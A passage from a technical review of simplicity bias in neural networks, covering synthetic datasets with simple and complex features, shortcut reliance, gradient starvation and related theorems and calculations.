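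The proof finds a lower bound for the first dataset and an upper bound for the second. Comparing the two, the conclusion follows if

$$(b - a)\,\tau \;\ge\; (n - b)\,\varepsilon + \psi \max_y\big(-\log p(y)\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of layers and $p(y)$ is the frequency of label $y$. In words, the gap between the two sets of depths must be wide compared with what the last layers can still add. The four assumptions do not guarantee this by themselves, so the proposition is best read as a statement about wide gaps, which is also how Murali and colleagues describe it informally. It compares two datasets as wholes and doesn't rank features within one network.

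Murali and colleagues grouped images from four datasets of small images by prediction depth and found that the deeper groups had higher conditional V-entropy, the uncertainty left after seeing the image. Adding a white patch to images of handwritten Japanese characters, in a different position for each of the ten classes, reduced the mean prediction depth from 5.25 to 1.06 and the conditional V-entropy from 0.0585 to 0.0024. Both measures were also lower for chest X-rays with a telltale drainage tube than for those without one.

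Those two changes differ greatly in size, however. The mean depth fell by four fifths, while V-information rose by about 0.056, only around 2% of the total uncertainty about which of ten equally common characters an image shows. V-information could hardly rise because the decoder here is an entire convolutional network, which can classify the characters almost perfectly with or without the patch. V-information reveals the difference in difficulty only when the decoder is weak, as when Fel and colleagues fit linear probes to successive layers.

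## Experiments on datasets built to contain a simple and a complex feature

The most direct way to test whether networks prefer simple features is to build data that contains both a simple feature and a complex one. Unlike with ordinary photographs, the experimenter then knows how complex each feature is and how well it predicts the label, and can change one of these properties while keeping the other fixed.

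### Slabs, digits and vehicles

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, start with the task of telling white swans from bears. Colour classifies nearly every picture correctly, except those of polar bears, and needs little more than a threshold. Shape could classify almost all the pictures correctly but is harder to extract. They built artificial data with the same structure.

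Each input is a list of 50 numbers, one per feature. A linear feature lies between 0.1 and 1 in the positive class and between −1 and −0.1 in the negative class, so a single threshold at 0 separates the classes. A slab feature divides the same range into separate intervals, called slabs, that alternate between the two classes. A classifier needs four thresholds to separate five slabs and six to separate seven. Shah and colleagues define a feature as simpler if a piecewise linear classifier that sees only that feature needs fewer pieces to reach the best possible accuracy.

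The dataset LMS-5 has one linear feature and 49 five-slab features. MS-(5,7) has one five-slab feature and 49 seven-slab features. Every feature predicts the label perfectly on its own, and all span the same range, so the simple feature has no advantage in scale. A random rotation then mixes the 50 feature values, so no single input coordinate corresponds to a feature.

The image version, MNIST-CIFAR, is the dataset of joined digits and photographs mentioned earlier. It pairs a handwritten 0 with a car and a handwritten 1 with a truck. Shah and colleagues treat the digit as the counterpart of the linear feature and the vehicle as the counterpart of the slabs, without counting linear pieces for either.

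To find out what a trained network relied on, the researchers randomised one group of features at a time, replacing their values in each test input with values drawn at random from the whole dataset. The features kept their usual distribution but no longer had any relation to the label. They then computed the AUC, which measures how well the network's scores separate positive from negative examples, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. If the AUC stays at 1.0, the network's ranking of the examples doesn't depend on the randomised features. If it falls to 0.5, the network relies on those features alone.

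| Dataset | Simple feature | Complex features | AUC with the simple feature randomised | AUC with the complex features randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMS-5 | linear | five-slab | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| MS-(5,7) | five-slab | seven-slab | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | digit | vehicle | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

The first two rows cover fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and the last covers four standard image networks. Randomising all the complex features left the distribution of scores essentially the same, so confidence did not fall even when 49 of the 50 features contradicted the remaining one.

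The networks could learn the complex features. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy on the slabs, and an image network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4%. When the data contained 249 complex features and one simple feature, networks with 2,000 hidden units still used only the simple one. The result also held for four activation functions, three optimisers, several strengths of regularisation, and initial weights scaled up or down by a factor of ten.

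The preference for the simple feature depends on the initial weights as well as on the data. Shah and colleagues took a network that already classified perfectly using seven-slab features and trained it on data that also contained a linear feature. It still relied partly on the slabs but also came to use the linear feature. When they started instead from a mix of those weights and at least half random ones, the trained network used only the linear feature.

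### When the simple feature predicts less well

A network loses no test accuracy on these datasets by ignoring the complex features, so Shah and colleagues made the simple feature less predictive. In a tenth of the examples, they gave the linear feature a value between −0.1 and 0.1 that was unrelated to the label. A classifier that uses only this feature has to guess on those examples and gets half right, which limits its accuracy to 95%. The other 49 features, all seven-slab, still predicted the label perfectly.

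Fully connected networks trained on 40,000 of these examples reached test accuracies of 94.0% to 94.9%, the best results from a search over 180 combinations of training settings. Their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers randomised the linear feature. When trained on data without the linear feature, networks of the same sizes learned the slabs and reached about 100%.

The networks classified between 98.4% and 99.9% of the training examples correctly, which is more than the linear feature alone allows. They had apparently memorised many of the ambiguous examples individually, although any one of the slab features would have been enough to classify them all.

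Description length doesn't easily explain this. In the formula of Marty and colleagues, a learner should switch to the better feature once the bits saved on prediction errors exceed the extra bits needed to describe the predictor. A linear predictor and a slab predictor both have to specify a direction among the 50 mixed inputs, but the slab predictor also needs five thresholds, which add 50 bits at ten bits each. Relying on the linear feature adds one bit for every ambiguous example, or 0.1 bits per example on average. An ideal compressor would switch after roughly 50/0.1 = 500 examples, and these networks had 40,000.

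This calculation is rough, and the switch could come much later when description length is estimated with an actual learner, as Marty and colleagues do. But the calculation suggests that a short program can describe a seven-slab feature, even though gradient descent has trouble finding that feature when an easier one is present. The networks in this experiment seem to rely on features that are easy to learn, which need not have the shortest descriptions.

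Combining several networks did not help, because they all relied on the same feature and made the same mistakes. When the linear feature was ambiguous in half the examples, single networks and ensembles of ten both scored about 75%. But when every feature was five-slab, different networks relied on different features, and an ensemble of ten improved on a single network by about 20%.

### Which features a network can read before training

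Counting linear pieces works for slabs but is little use for shape or texture. In the same year, Hermann and Lampinen's *What shapes feature representations?* used a measure that works for any feature a researcher can label. They trained linear probes on the upper layers of untrained networks with random weights, which avoids the circularity in the complexity score K.

Each picture in their main dataset shows one object at a random position and angle, with one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They used two convolutional networks, the 50-layer residual network and the older AlexNet. In both, colour was the easiest feature to read before training, followed by shape and then texture. Probes could read all three well above chance, and could read colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer.

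Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks on images in which two of the features each predicted the label perfectly. In both architectures, colour was much easier to decode from the trained network than shape, and shape much easier than texture. The feature that was harder to decode sometimes became even harder to decode than before training, although it also predicted the label perfectly.

The order matched the order seen in the untrained networks, but with only two pairs of features, chance alone would produce this match one time in four. The image experiments also measured what the networks represented, which can differ from what their decisions relied on.

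The ranking is also specific to these images. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to show the reverse order, classifying by texture rather than shape. Which is easier seems to depend on how large, varied and distinct the shapes and textures are, so researchers have to measure readability on the images they are studying.

A second experiment measured reliance directly, without images. Each input had 32 binary values. Half encoded an easy feature that a single linear layer can extract, and half encoded a hard feature, based on XOR, that it cannot. The hard feature's predictivity was always 0.9, while the easy feature's varied from 0.5 to 1. Hermann and Lampinen trained five-layer networks and tested them on data in which one of the two features no longer predicted the label.

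When the easy feature predicted poorly, the networks relied on the hard one. By the time the easy feature's predictivity reached 0.8, they preferred it, even though the hard feature was still more predictive. Hermann and Lampinen conclude that the networks trade predictivity for ease of learning.

The networks' reliance on the simple feature may have been reasonable given how little data they had. There were only 256 training examples, and a tenth of them contradicted the hard feature. With so few examples, even a good statistical learner might choose a simple rule that is right 80% of the time over a complex one that it cannot yet estimate reliably. The noisy-linear experiment of Shah and colleagues is stronger evidence of simplicity bias, because their networks had enough examples to learn the complex features and still did not use them.

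### Varying predictivity and availability separately

In both studies the difference between easy and hard features was one of kind, such as linear against XOR. Hermann and colleagues built a generator that varies predictivity and availability by degrees and independently of each other. It starts from two hidden values, $z_s$ for the potential shortcut and $z_c$ for the core feature. For an example with label $y$, which is +1 or −1, it draws them from

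$$\begin{bmatrix} z_s \\ z_c \end{bmatrix} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\begin{bmatrix} y\mu_s \\ y\mu_c \end{bmatrix}, \begin{bmatrix} 1 & \sigma \\ \sigma & 1 \end{bmatrix}\right).$$

The mean $\mu$ sets the predictivity. The sign of the value matches the label 90% of the time with $\mu = 1.28$ and 85% of the time with $\mu = 1.04$. The parameter $\sigma$ makes the two values correlated even within a class.

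The network never sees the hidden values themselves. The generator embeds each one in a space of 100 dimensions, by multiplying it by a random direction $w_i$ of length 1 and a factor $\alpha_i$, and then adds the two results:

$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c.$$

The factor $\alpha$ is the amplification. A larger value makes the feature account for more of the input's variation, as a brighter or more often repeated cue would. The generator can also pass an embedded feature through several random nonlinear layers before the addition. The number of these layers is the nesting, and recovering the original value takes more computation as it increases.

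Some reliance on the less predictive feature can be correct, because it still carries information. Suppose the predictivities are 0.85 and 0.9 and $\sigma$ is 0.6. The best possible classifier then weights the two values in proportion to

$$\mu_s - \sigma\mu_c = 0.27 \quad \text{and} \quad \mu_c - \sigma\mu_s = 0.66,$$

so it gives the core feature about two and a half times the weight of the other. Hermann and colleagues therefore measure how far a network departs from this optimum. They compute its decisions on a grid of $n = 900$ pairs of hidden values and define

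$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left(\Big|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\text{sign}(z_{s,i})\Big| - \Big|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\text{sign}(z_{c,i})\Big|\right).$$

When the decisions $\hat{y}_i$ are coded as 0 and 1, reliance is 1 for a network that uses only the shortcut, −1 for one that uses only the core feature, and 0 for one that uses both equally. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus the optimal classifier's reliance.

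In the main experiments, the core feature had a predictivity of 0.9, neither feature was nested, and the networks trained on 3,200 examples. Hermann and colleagues varied the predictivity of the shortcut and the ratio $\alpha_s/\alpha_c$, and averaged the results over ten runs. The default network was fully connected, with eight layers of 128 units. When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the amplified one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied more on it even if it was less predictive than the core feature.

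Hermann and colleagues then varied the architecture, using a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 and an amplification ratio of 64. Deeper networks had more bias. In a separate comparison with equal predictivities and a ratio of 32, networks with nonlinear units (ReLU or tanh) had more bias than purely linear networks. A single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce the bias. Hermann and colleagues also derive the contrast between linear and ReLU networks mathematically, under simplifying assumptions.

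The nesting experiment kept the amplification of the two features equal and nested only the core feature. The networks relied more on the shallow feature than on the deeply nested one. This result is more direct evidence about simplicity bias than the others, because nesting is defined by the number of layers needed to produce the feature. It was tested less, though, with three runs per setting compared with ten for amplification.

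For the image version, Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square on each picture and used the two hidden values to set their colours. The circle, which served as the shortcut, had between one and five times the area of the square. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, on these pictures. When the two colours were equally predictive, the network's bias towards the circle grew with the circle's size. When the circle had four times the area of the square, the network favoured it even if its colour was less predictive. They suggest that size may help to explain why networks use backgrounds instead of smaller foreground objects, and they follow this up with photographs of birds and faces.

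### Whether amplification is a form of simplicity

"Availability" covers both amplification and nesting, but only nesting clearly changes how much computation a feature takes. Multiplying a feature by 64 does not change the number of layers, thresholds or linear pieces needed to compute it, or how well a linear probe can decode it. Rescaling the inputs to have equal variance in every direction would remove the effect of amplification, but would not make a seven-slab feature linear.

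Amplifying a feature changes how fast a network learns it. Suppose the output of a linear model contains the term $v\alpha z$, where $v$ is a weight that training adjusts. The gradient with respect to $v$ is proportional to $\alpha$, and any change in $v$ is multiplied by $\alpha$ again in the output. The feature's contribution therefore grows at a rate proportional to $\alpha^2$. If $\alpha$ is 64 times as large for the shortcut as for the other feature, the model initially learns the shortcut 4,096 times as fast. With enough training, a linear model can still reach the same solution regardless of amplification, because only one linear function minimizes squared error on these data. What a nonlinear network learns first can affect which function it learns in the end.

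A similar explanation probably applies to the circles and squares. Reading the colour of a large circle takes much the same operations as reading the colour of a small square. But residual networks average their activations over all positions in the image before computing class scores, so an object with four times the area contributes roughly four times as much to the average.

Simplicity and amplification seem better described as two separate causes of availability. This matters for the argument that simplicity leads to shortcuts, since a network could rely on the background because it fills most of the picture, even if the bird were just as simple to recognise. In Waterbirds, the background may well be both larger and simpler than the bird.

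The slab experiments support simplicity bias in the narrow sense, because all their features have the same range. The MNIST-CIFAR result is less clear, because a white digit on a black background has very high contrast as well as a simple form. K doesn't always separate these two causes either, because amplifying a feature lowers its score unless the researcher standardises the features.

### How a simple feature delays a complex one

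Shah and colleagues looked at the network at the end of training. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) measured how long a network takes to learn the core feature when a spurious one is present. They criticise earlier work for defining an easy feature in very different ways, including definitions under which the features differ only in noise. Their inputs are lists of +1s and −1s, and each feature is a function of its own part of the list.

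One family of functions is parity, the product of $d$ inputs. Parity gets much harder to learn as $d$ grows, because the inputs reveal nothing about the product until all of them are combined. The other family is the staircase, the sign of

$$x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + \dots + x_1x_2\cdots x_d.$$

Here each term builds on the one before, so a network can learn the function step by step. The core feature always equals the label. The spurious feature matches the label with probability $\lambda$, so $\lambda$ is its predictivity. When $\lambda = 0.5$, the spurious feature is unrelated to the label.

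Qiu and colleagues trained two-layer networks on a stream of fresh examples. The networks learned the core feature later when the spurious feature was simpler or when the spurious correlation was stronger (higher $\lambda$). Even a spurious feature nearly as complex as the core feature caused some delay. Raising $\lambda$ had little effect up to about 0.8 and a large effect beyond that. The networks always learned the core feature eventually, and they learned it perfectly even at $\lambda = 0.99$.

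A short calculation explains much of the delay. Suppose one part of the network has fully learned the spurious feature and the rest has learned nothing yet. The network then gives probability $\lambda$ to the label that the spurious feature indicates. On the fraction $\lambda$ of examples where this is right, the remaining error is $1 - \lambda$. On the other $1 - \lambda$ of examples, the error is $\lambda$. The average error is

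$$\lambda(1-\lambda) + (1-\lambda)\lambda = 2\lambda(1-\lambda),$$

compared with $\tfrac12$ for a network that has to guess. The gradient that drives learning of the core feature shrinks by the ratio of the two, $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$. This is 0.64 for $\lambda = 0.8$, 0.19 for $\lambda = 0.95$ and 0.04 for $\lambda = 0.99$. A simpler spurious feature does more harm because the network learns it sooner, so the reduced gradient applies for more of the training.

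This seems to conflict with the noisy-linear experiment, in which networks never learned the perfectly predictive slabs despite up to ten million updates. The results probably differ because Shah and colleagues used a fixed set of 40,000 examples. Once a network has memorised the exceptions to the simple rule, almost no error remains to drive further learning, whereas a constant supply of fresh examples prevents this memorisation. Qiu and colleagues also trained on fixed datasets and found that the delay then led to worse final performance. With 20,000 examples of the parity task, in many runs the network still had not learned the core feature well by the end.

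They repeated the test with MNIST-CIFAR-style images. The core task was to tell trucks from cars, and the spurious half of the image showed zeros and ones, sevens and nines, or dresses and coats, in increasing order of difficulty. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the harder spurious features reduced final performance less. But a spurious feature more complex than a digit can still reduce accuracy considerably. In a more demanding version, where the core task was cats against dogs and the spurious feature was trucks against cars, networks trained with the correlation reached about 69% accuracy on balanced test data, compared with about 85% for those trained without it.

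### From built datasets to ordinary images

The same architecture learns the slabs when the linear feature is absent and ignores them when it is present. Nothing else has changed, so the presence of the simpler feature must cause the network to ignore the slabs. Observing a finished network could not establish this.

It is much less clear how often ordinary images present a choice between a simple and a complex feature. Shah and colleagues offer only a conjecture that their findings apply more widely, and they assume rather than show that spurious features in real data are simple. Their experiments also make the choice unusually stark.

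In the main datasets, the simple feature predicts the label perfectly, so the network never sees an example in which that feature is wrong. Real spurious features usually have exceptions, such as the 5% of Waterbirds images with the wrong background. Experiments by Qiu and colleagues suggest that a network eventually learns the core feature even when exceptions are rare, if there is plenty of data.

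The complex features in these datasets also give a network few simple cues to the label. A slab feature has the same average value in both classes, so its correlation with the label is zero. A waterbird differs from a landbird in many partial ways, including the colour of the plumage and the outline of the neck, and a network can learn these first and refine them later. The staircase functions are closer to this case, and networks trained on them learned the core and spurious features at the same time. Real features also overlap, whereas all these designs except the coloured objects of Hermann and Lampinen put them in separate parts or directions of the input.

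Most of the networks in these experiments also started from random weights, but people who build image classifiers often start from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Qiu and colleagues found that such pretrained networks were far less sensitive to the complexity of the spurious feature and the strength of its correlation. This fits the result of Shah and colleagues for networks that started out using the slabs. A pretrained network can already detect many complex features, so using those features may no longer be hard.

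Popular benchmarks do not show how common the problem is, because their makers also chose the features. Qiu and colleagues found that Waterbirds and coloured versions of MNIST behave like their parity data, with a spurious feature far simpler than the core one. Training varied much more on datasets not built for this purpose, including CelebA and two text datasets.

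## What mathematical models prove

The slab experiments show that adding a simpler feature can make a network ignore a complex one, but they don't explain how gradient descent causes this. Some models are small or idealised enough to solve exactly, and for these the mechanism can be derived mathematically. In several of them, though, the feature the network relies on is larger or more strongly correlated with the label than the one it neglects, and takes at least as much computation.

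### Two linear features

The smallest useful model has two inputs and no hidden layer. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, use it to check a theorem about much wider networks. Each example has a label $y$ and a spurious attribute $a$, both +1 or −1, and $a$ equals $y$ with probability $p$. The input is

$$x = (b_c\, y,\; b_s\, a),$$

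where $b_c$ and $b_s$ set the sizes of the core and spurious features. The model multiplies the two inputs by weights $w_c$ and $w_s$, adds the results to get a score, and predicts the sign of the score.

Suppose that both weights start at zero and that the loss is logistic, $\log(1 + e^{-m})$. Here $m$ is the margin, the label times the score, which is positive when the model is right. At zero weights the loss has the same slope for every example, so the first gradient step moves the weights in the direction of the average of $yx$. Since $y^2 = 1$ and the average of $ya$ is $p - (1-p)$, this direction is

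$$\big(b_c,\; b_s(2p-1)\big).$$

With $b_c = 1$, $b_s = 2$ and $p = 0.9$, the weights are in the ratio 1 to 1.6. A gull in a forest has $y = 1$ and $a = -1$, so its input is $(1, -2)$. Its score is proportional to $1 - 3.2 = -2.2$, so the model classifies it as a landbird. On the same scale, a gull at sea scores $+4.2$.

More generally, the first step misclassifies the exceptions whenever $b_s^2(2p-1) > b_c^2$. A feature's size is squared for the same reason that amplification is. Both features are linear and take the same computation to read, so the first step favors the spurious one only because it is stronger.

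The mistake is also temporary as long as the training data contain some exceptions. Gradient descent eventually turns the weights towards the direction with the largest margin for their length, which here gives the spurious feature no weight. If $p = 1$, there are no exceptions, so the weights stay in the ratio of $b_c$ to $b_s$, and the spurious feature supplies $b_s^2/(b_c^2 + b_s^2)$ of the score, or 80% in this example.

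The theorem of Fazla and Hashemi concerns networks in the limit of infinite width. In this limit, training follows a fixed function called the neural tangent kernel, which gives the amount by which a gradient step on one example changes the network's output on another. They assume that separate subnetworks process the core and spurious features, with strengths $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$ in the kernel. At the start of training, the two subnetworks' outputs then grow at rates of $\beta_c/2$ and $\beta_s(2p-1)/2$. If

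$$\beta_s(2p-1) > \beta_c,$$

the spurious subnetwork learns faster. For some initial period the expected margin is then negative on the exceptions and positive on all other examples. The theorem does not give the length of this period or describe the trained network.

They call this inequality the simplicity bias condition, although they leave "strength" undefined and the condition does not involve complexity. They also apply it to the two-input model, with $b$ in place of $\beta$, and report that the loss on the exceptions changes around the point where the two sides are equal. But a linear model's kernel contains the squares of the feature sizes, so $\beta$ corresponds to $b^2$, and the unsquared condition is stricter than necessary. With $b_c = 1$, $b_s = 1.2$ and $p = 0.9$, the condition fails ($0.96 < 1$), yet the first step gives the exceptions a negative score ($1 - 1.15 = -0.15$).

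A second version of the theorem lets the strengths of the core and spurious features vary between examples. Whether an exception's loss rises at the start then depends on how its spurious strength compares with its core strength, and on the dataset's totals for both. The loss on a gull in front of a faint, blurred forest could fall from the first step, while the loss on a gull in front of a vivid forest rises. Strength would therefore explain some of the differences among exceptions, as well as those between groups.

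### Gradient starvation

In the two-input model, the features affect each other's learning because they share one loss. For each example, the logistic gradient contains the factor

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{m}},$$

which is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.02 at a margin of 4. The same factor multiplies the updates to every weight. Once the spurious feature has produced a large margin, the core feature's weight therefore receives almost no gradient, however useful the core feature would be under other conditions.

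The case $p = 1$ can be solved exactly. Suppose first that the model has only the core feature, with $b_c = 1$. If $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate and the steps are small, the margin follows

$$m + e^m = t + 1,$$

and reaches 3 at $t = 22.1$. Adding a spurious feature with $b_s = 2$ makes the margin grow $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$ times as fast at any given value, so $t$ becomes $5t$ in the equation. At the same $t = 22.1$ the margin is now 4.67, of which the core feature contributes a fifth, or 0.93. Training for the same time has produced less than a third of the core signal that it produced when the core feature was alone.

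Researchers call this effect gradient starvation, and Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues analysed it formally in *Gradient Starvation* (2021). According to Hermann and colleagues, the theory explains how minimising cross-entropy can lead a network to learn some predictive features and miss others. It includes a formal measure of strength that determines which features are likely to dominate. Hermann and colleagues object that this measure combines predictivity and availability, so it cannot show which of the two made a feature dominate.

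Training examples that contradict the shortcut limit the starvation. If the model relies on the background, a gull in a forest has a negative margin and its factor stays above 0.5, so it continues to push the model towards the bird's anatomy. This effect stops if the network memorises the example, as probably happened in the noisy-linear experiment of Shah and colleagues.

### The kernel theorems

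The two-input model has no hidden units. Hermann and colleagues study what changes with one hidden layer, again in the wide limit. They use the two hidden values from their synthetic data, with amplifications $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$. The class means $\mu_s$ and $\mu_c$ set the predictivities.

To define reliance, they multiply one feature by a factor near 1 and compute how closely the new prediction function aligns with the old one. The alignment is 1 if one function is a constant multiple of the other. The sensitivity $\zeta$ to a feature is a derivative of the alignment with respect to that feature's factor, and they look for the lowest order of derivative at which the two features' sensitivities differ.

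If the hidden units are linear, the two sensitivities are equal at every order, and Hermann and colleagues conclude that linear networks have no availability bias. This result is weaker than it appears, because a linear network's kernel allows only one function to be learned from these data. Rescaling a feature only multiplies that function by a constant, so the alignment stays at 1. The function gives the hidden values weights of $\alpha_s^2\mu_s$ and $\alpha_c^2\mu_c$, so doubling a feature's amplification still quadruples its weight, as in the two-input model. The same paper's synthetic experiments, which compared trained networks with the best possible classifier, are better evidence that linear networks have little bias.

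With ReLU units the kernel leaves two functions, and rescaling a feature changes their proportions. The sensitivities agree up to the eighth derivative. At the ninth,

$$|\zeta_s| - |\zeta_c| = \frac{5670\,(\alpha_s\alpha_c\mu_s\mu_c)^8}{(\alpha_s^2\mu_s^2 + \alpha_c^2\mu_c^2)^9}\,\big(\alpha_s^2\mu_s^2 - \alpha_c^2\mu_c^2\big).$$

Only the last bracket can be negative, so the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $\alpha\mu$. If the features are equally predictive, the network is always more sensitive to the more amplified one.

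When predictivity differs, the product gives an exchange rate between predictivity and amplification. A core feature with a predictivity of 0.9 has $\mu_c = 1.282$, and a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 has $\mu_s = 1.036$. The shortcut wins once

$$\frac{\alpha_s}{\alpha_c} > \frac{1.282}{1.036} \approx 1.24.$$

Making the less predictive feature only a quarter larger would be enough to reverse the preference.

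The threshold of 1.24 depends on several idealisations. The theorem applies to infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer. Hermann and colleagues also replace the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation and assume that the examples of each class lie very close to their mean. The last assumption conflicts with the worked example, which assumes a variance of 1 to convert 0.9 to 1.282. If the examples were that close to their mean, the classes would hardly overlap, and both features would predict the label almost perfectly. The threshold therefore comes from applying the theorem to data outside its assumptions.

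The quadratic approximation seems less of a problem, because in the same calculation with the exact ReLU kernel, the first difference appears in the seventh derivative instead of the ninth but has the same sign.

A difference that first appears in such a high derivative is extremely small for modest changes of scale. If the two products $\alpha\mu$ are equal and one feature grows by 10%, the alignment falls by less than one part in ten billion with either kernel. The theorem therefore gives the direction of the bias, but its size has to come from the experiments. The theorem also covers only amplification and not nesting, the property in those experiments that changes how much computation a feature takes.

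### Why networks learn in stages

In the wide limit, each weight barely moves from its random starting value, so the network's hidden units never adapt to the data. Many theorists think this poorly describes practical networks, whose hidden units learn features. When the initial weights are very small, the hidden units adapt, and the network tends to learn one component of the solution at a time.

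A two-layer linear network with one hidden unit per feature is enough to produce these stages. Suppose that the features are uncorrelated with each other, all have variance 1, and have covariance $s_i$ with the label. The effective weight of feature $i$ is the product of two weights, one in each layer. If the two start equal and training minimises half the squared error in small steps, this product $u_i$ follows

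$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = 2u_i\,(s_i - u_i).$$

The factor $u_i$ on the right appears because each layer's gradient is proportional to the weight in the other layer. A feature's effective weight therefore grows very slowly while it is tiny, then quickly, and then levels off at $s_i$.

If two features have covariances of 0.8 and 0.4 and both start with a product of 0.0001, the first reaches half its final value at $t = 5.6$ and the second at $t = 10.4$. The first is 90% learned before the second is 10% learned. The second layer and the small initial weights together cause this sequence. In a single-layer network, the factor $u_i$ is absent, and both features reach half their final values at $t = 0.7$ if they start from zero.

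Between the stages, the loss stays nearly constant while the network is close to a saddle point, a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but some change of the weights would still reduce the loss. In this sequence, called saddle-to-saddle dynamics, each escape from a saddle brings another hidden unit into use, so the network passes through functions that need one unit, then two, and so on. This helps explain why networks learn increasingly complex functions, if complexity means the number of units in effective use.

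In this small model, however, every feature needs exactly one unit, and the order in which the network learns features depends on their covariance with the label. The network learns a feature with strong covariance first, whether it is spurious or core. This order describes only when the network learns each feature. Given enough time, it learns them all, each with the weight that minimises the squared error.

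### A linear shortcut and an XOR core feature

Isolating the effect of complexity requires a model in which both features have the same size. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove a result for such a model in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each input consists of $d$ values of +1 or −1. The label is $-x_1x_2$, so the core feature is XOR, essentially the two-pixel product used earlier to explain V-information. A third value, $x_3$, equals the label except on a fraction $q$ of examples, and the remaining values are noise.

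Their network has two layers with ReLU units, both trained by SGD on fresh batches with the logistic loss. Earlier work had shown that, without a spurious feature, such a network learns XOR from a number of examples that grows as $d$ times a power of $\log d$. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that when the spurious feature is added and $q$ is small enough, accuracy after a comparable amount of training is close to 1 on ordinary examples and close to 0 on exceptions.

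The proof follows the weights of each hidden unit. At first the network's output is close to zero, and the gradient on the weight for $x_3$ is roughly proportional to the average of $yx_3$, which is $1 - 2q$, so this gradient is substantial from the first step.

XOR gives no such push, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each uncorrelated with the label. A hidden unit learns from the combination of the two only on inputs where the other values put it close enough to its ReLU threshold that a change in $x_1$ or $x_2$ can switch it on or off. With small random weights, this happens on about a $1/\sqrt{d}$ fraction of inputs. The XOR part of the weights still grows, but at a rate roughly proportional to its own size, and it starts about $\sqrt{d}$ times smaller than the weights as a whole.

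At this early stage, the network learns the spurious feature, $x_3$, faster than the core feature, XOR. Later, $x_3$ also slows the learning of XOR. As the weight for $x_3$ grows, the margins on ordinary examples become large, and the gradient for XOR shrinks exponentially with the average margin. This amounts to gradient starvation, proved for a network whose hidden units learn and whose features differ in complexity.

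The most restrictive assumption is that the fraction of exceptions, $q$, shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as the input length $d$ grows. The theorem therefore describes a limit with almost no exceptions, and does not cover a fixed fraction such as the 5% in Waterbirds. It also requires very small initial weights, and a batch size and network width that grow with $d$. The large batches can make the result stronger. With the smallest initial weights, they give the network far more data than it would need to learn XOR alone, and it still doesn't learn XOR.

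LaBonte and Muthukumar give simulations and an idealised calculation for a fixed $q$. In simulations with 100 inputs and ten hidden units, the network could learn XOR when exceptions were common enough. The spurious weights grew and then shrank, and around step 500 several units learned XOR, while others kept the spurious feature. With the more frequent exceptions, networks with 50 units eventually classified both groups perfectly, so retaining the spurious feature did not prevent correct classification.

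The calculation treats a single hidden unit. The spurious weight grows until the margin reaches

$$\gamma = \log\frac{1-q}{q},$$

at which the model gives probability $1-q$ to the label that the spurious feature indicates. From then on, the XOR weight grows exponentially at the rate $2q(1-q)\gamma$. The factor $2q(1-q)$ is the average error that remains after a network has fully learned the spurious feature, which also appeared in the explanation of the delays that Qiu and colleagues measured. The XOR weight catches up with the spurious weight after a time of

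$$\frac{\log\big(\sqrt{\gamma}/w_0\big)}{2q(1-q)\gamma},$$

where $w_0$ is its initial size. With $w_0 = 0.01$, the formula gives these times, in units of steps times learning rate:

| Fraction of exceptions $q$ | Time for XOR to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.6 |
| 0.05 | 18.4 |
| 0.01 | 59 |
| 0.001 | 404 |

The times are approximate because the calculation ignores how the growing XOR weight affects the margins. They still show how the theorem fits with the finding of Qiu and colleagues that networks trained on fresh examples always learned the core feature eventually. The delay is finite for any fixed fraction of exceptions, but in the limit that the theorem describes, exceptions become so rare that the delay is longer than the training.

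Of the proofs described here, this one supports simplicity bias most directly, because the two features have the same size but differ in complexity. But it compares extremes, since neither value in XOR is informative alone. A core feature with informative parts, such as a bird's beak and feet, would get a gradient signal from the first training step, so its disadvantage could be much smaller.

### The cost of a hypothesis and the cost of the data

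The models so far describe how gradient descent proceeds over time. Marty and colleagues leave out the training procedure and ask which predictor a learner should choose, given $N$ examples, to get the shortest description of the labels. Their formula, introduced earlier in connection with good generalisation, follows in a few steps.

Suppose a sender wants to transmit labels to someone who already has the images. The sender first transmits a predictor $p$, which takes $L(p)$ bits. Each label then takes $-\log_2 p(y \mid x)$ bits, which is small if the predictor gave the true label a high probability. On average, the number of bits per label is the unavoidable uncertainty about the label plus an excess $D(p)$ from using $p$ in place of the true probabilities. The uncertainty is the same for every predictor, so the best predictor minimises $L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$, the bits for the predictor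 plus the expected excess bits for the $N$ labels.

Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, where the task was to tell digits below 5 from the rest. The images were split between two environments. In the first, digits below 5 were green and the rest were red, and in the second the colours were reversed.

In the first experiment, the reversed environment supplied a quarter of the images and the labels contained no errors. Colour alone therefore predicted the label 75% of the time, and encoding the labels from colour took 0.81 more bits per example than encoding them from perfectly read digits. Suppose, for illustration, that reading digits takes 1,000 more bits to describe than reading colour. A learner should then switch to the digits after about $1{,}000/0.81 \approx 1{,}230$ examples. If colour were right 95% of the time, the difference would be 0.29 bits per example, and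 the switch would come after about 3,500 examples. A shortcut therefore lasts longer when it is more predictive or has a larger advantage in simplicity.

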